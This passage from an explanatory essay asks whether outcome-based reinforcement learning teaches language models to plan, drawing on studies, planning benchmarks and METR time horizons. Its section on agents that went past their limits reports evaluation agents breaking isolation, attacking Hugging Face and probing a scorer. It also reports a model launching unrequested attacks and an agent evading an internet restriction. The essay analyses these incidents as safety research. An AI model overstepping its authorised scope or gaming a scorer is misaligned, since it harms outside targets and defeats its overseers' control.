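Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that the base models could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used.

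*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote words like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which was trained from that model with reinforcement learning, wrote them more often, but responses with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They looked at 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Of 14 models that learned from examples of other models' reasoning, 13 started using the word. So the word mostly comes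 from training data, and a model can improve greatly without it. A model could still reconsider its steps in other words, but Kou and colleagues found that none of the other common openers they counted, such as "hmm" and "hold on", replaced it.

Several groups have replied that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues found. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that much longer training expands what a model can solve. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters so that they knew which skills the model had. After the model had learned two operations separately, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one after the other, and this carried over to longer combinations it had not practised. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect.

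However, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen some examples of chains. Otherwise the model didn't improve, even though it could solve each part.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. If the base model can carry out each step and produces a complete solution at least once in a feasible number of attempts, training makes such solutions more frequent. A model that can do the steps but never combines them successfully gets no reward to learn from. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve until a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps gave them occasional successes.

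A little teaching can also help with problems that a model always fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models about 20 worked solutions near the edge of their ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. The share of problems that models solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

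Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest case of reinforcement learning producing something new in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They first trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for correct format and the right final symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

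The model trained with GRPO had learned to combine steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could go from "bae" straight to "a". A comparison model that learned only by copying its own successful attempts found fewer valid shortcuts and many more invalid ones. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid steps, whereas GRPO also discourages whatever is common in failures.

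These shortcuts were new, but they aren't evidence of more planning. The model now produces in one step a result it used to work out in two, which is closer to a learned heuristic. The token limit rewarded it for storing results, as we would expect from the earlier arguments about limited computing time. A new strategy can therefore involve less explicit calculation than the old one.

Results from very large models are harder to interpret. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with a trillion weights. They report that it first learned to solve a wider range of problems, then became more reliable within that range. It also began to check its work and pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel. But the first stage of training deliberately gave long correct answers more influence than short ones, which would encourage long reasoning whether or not all of it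 was useful.

Most of the evidence suggests that outcome rewards strengthen and recombine what a model learned from text, including people's written plans. This supports the view that training favours planning where it is already available, but not the view that training has to invent it. On long tasks, making an existing ability more reliable can look from outside like adding a new one. If an agent's success rate on each step of a 20-step task rises from 50% to 95%, its chance of finishing the task rises from about one in a million to 36%.

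### Whether written plans guide what follows

A model that writes "try the east corridor first" may have chosen the corridor through its written reasoning, or it may have already chosen it and written reasoning that played no part in the choice. The probing study by Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) supports the first explanation for tasks with many steps, since the answer became readable only near the end of the reasoning.

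One of their two main models is directly relevant to outcome training because they trained it with GRPO on the study's 12 tasks. They expected it to show the most planning that such tasks would produce, but its planning horizon was also short. For the next two tokens, a probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time. Accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth token, the furthest they tested, although it declined less on tasks with a very regular pattern.

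They also tried to predict how long the reasoning would be. This worked well on two tasks, including counting digits, where the length of the reasoning follows the length of the question. The model has already read the question, so these predictions don't show that it had planned its whole response. The predictions were poor on a task where the length depends on the route between two points.

The written reasoning mattered less on easy questions. Xu and colleagues made the model Qwen3-32B answer at once when an early probe reading was confident. With a strict threshold, this method skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions and 12.4% of general knowledge questions, and average accuracy over all tasks barely changed. It never skipped the reasoning when the task was counting digits. A written plan may therefore have little effect on the answer to an easy question, but the model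 seems to need the text on hard multi-step problems.

When a model needs its written reasoning to solve a task, much of the planning can happen in that text. A robot's language model might write that the east corridor takes four moves and the west corridor nine, then use those figures to choose east. Each forward pass needs to look only a little way ahead, but together the passes predict the results of two actions and choose between them. This is outcome-directed planning if the written predictions determine the choice. Researchers could test this by changing the four to fourteen and checking whether the model then chooses west.

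In a related test, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps, inserted one arithmetic error in a copy, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word within the next two sentences. For the open model OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made these words a better signal of errors, but it also made the model more likely to write them in general. Kou and colleagues also cite studies in which checks after an answer mostly confirmed it, and in which suppressing such words did little harm to trained models. Counting these words is a poor way to measure planning, since they are only partly a response to errors and trained models do nearly as well without them.

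### The sceptics' planning tests

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models retrieve plausible plans instead of working them out. His group's best-known test uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. A program checks whether the model's plan works. In a second version, the group replaces words such as "stack" and "pick up" with unrelated ones but keeps the rules the same. A search program that used only the rules would do equally well on both versions.

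In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on planning puzzles. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles but only 52.8% of the reworded ones. Earlier language models solved at most about 63% of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the reworded ones. Outcome training was thus associated with much better planning, but that planning still depended on familiar words.

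The gap has since narrowed. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Rewording the problems still lowered the scores of the models they tested, but less than it had for earlier models. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are no longer a good guide to what language models can't do.

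A model may fail the reworded puzzles even if it plans. A model that plans in writing has to keep track of strange words over a long text, and if it gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time, it still fails about a third of the puzzles. Solving new puzzles with unfamiliar words doesn't prove that a model plans, but it makes stored plans a less likely explanation.

### Longer tasks

Soares predicted that success at long tasks would come together with persistence past obstacles. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured success at long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time take those people. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

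METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about six times in those 29 months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

These figures are approximate. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is only about a third of a doubling, so the growth remains. METR also warned in May that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The speed of growth is less certain than the growth itself. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by others are closer to four months.

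A time horizon also doesn't measure persistence. A task may take a person 12 hours because they have to read unfamiliar code, which a model can do in minutes without meeting any obstacles. And a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works on its own for 12 hours or can plan that far ahead.

### Agents that went past their limits

Evidence about obstacles comes from incidents and safety tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

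In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before its release with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web (September 2026), the model carried out a serious attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same month, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

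These findings fit Soares's first prediction fairly well. As models became able to do longer tasks, some also got past limits that people had set. But the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could come from greater ability alone, with no change in willingness to ignore the limits of the task. If both models tried the attack in 35% of runs, and the older one succeeded in 18% of its tries and the newer one in 83%, they would produce almost exactly these figures. To separate ability from willingness, researchers would need to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

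A system can be persistent without ignoring limits, like Byrnes's planner that also scores whether humans remain in control. But outcome rewards do little to strengthen that preference unless developers add a term for it. In the GRPO example, an attempt that broke a rule to get the right answer would receive the same 1.73.

Soares's second prediction was that a system's target may differ from the one its makers trained or asked for. The July incident gives this less support. Learning how a scorer works is a plausible step towards a high score, which is close to what outcome training rewards. Studying the scorer is far from what OpenAI wanted, but it isn't a new aim unrelated to training.

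### Three explanations

At least three explanations fit some of this behaviour, and they can be true together.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The agents planned towards the scored result | Their interest in the scorer in July | Why about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join in |
| Training reinforced habits such as "if one way is blocked, try another" | Why agents treat a restriction much like a software error | How agents combined many steps in surroundings that were probably new to them |
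| The prompt and surrounding software supplied the goal | Why the behaviour occurs in some runs and settings but not others | Why two models in similar tests behaved so differently |

The first explanation is closest to the argument that hard outcomes demand planning. The agents' messages may show that they predicted what their actions would lead to, but written plans don't always drive behaviour. A real experiment would change what the agents believed about the scorer and check whether their actions changed too.

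The habit explanation is stronger than it may seem. A software agent meets thousands of errors in training and is rewarded for getting around them. The outcome reward doesn't teach it to distinguish a missing file from a deliberate restriction. But to produce a long attack on an unfamiliar system, the habit would have to include choosing each step based on what the last one revealed, which is much of what a planner does.

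The prompt can give an agent a goal without mentioning any forbidden method. For example, an agent that has to score well in a cybersecurity evaluation already has a reason to look for weaknesses. The software around the agent also matters. In July, an aim could have spread and persisted through the agents' messages, like the harmful typo that one copy of a system passes to others.

However, if the UK tests gave both models the same instructions, the gap between them must come largely from the models rather than the prompt. The models may differ in ability, in habits, or in how strongly each tends to stay within limits.

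None of these findings shows a lasting goal. The July agents all faced the same evaluation, so their behaviour is evidence of an aim within one task. If a model went beyond the task in test after test, that tendency would be lasting, but it could be a habit, like that of the robot whose stored turns always take it past the charger. It would be evidence of a lasting goal if a model pursued the same outcome across unrelated tasks when neither the prompt nor the scoring gave it a reason to.
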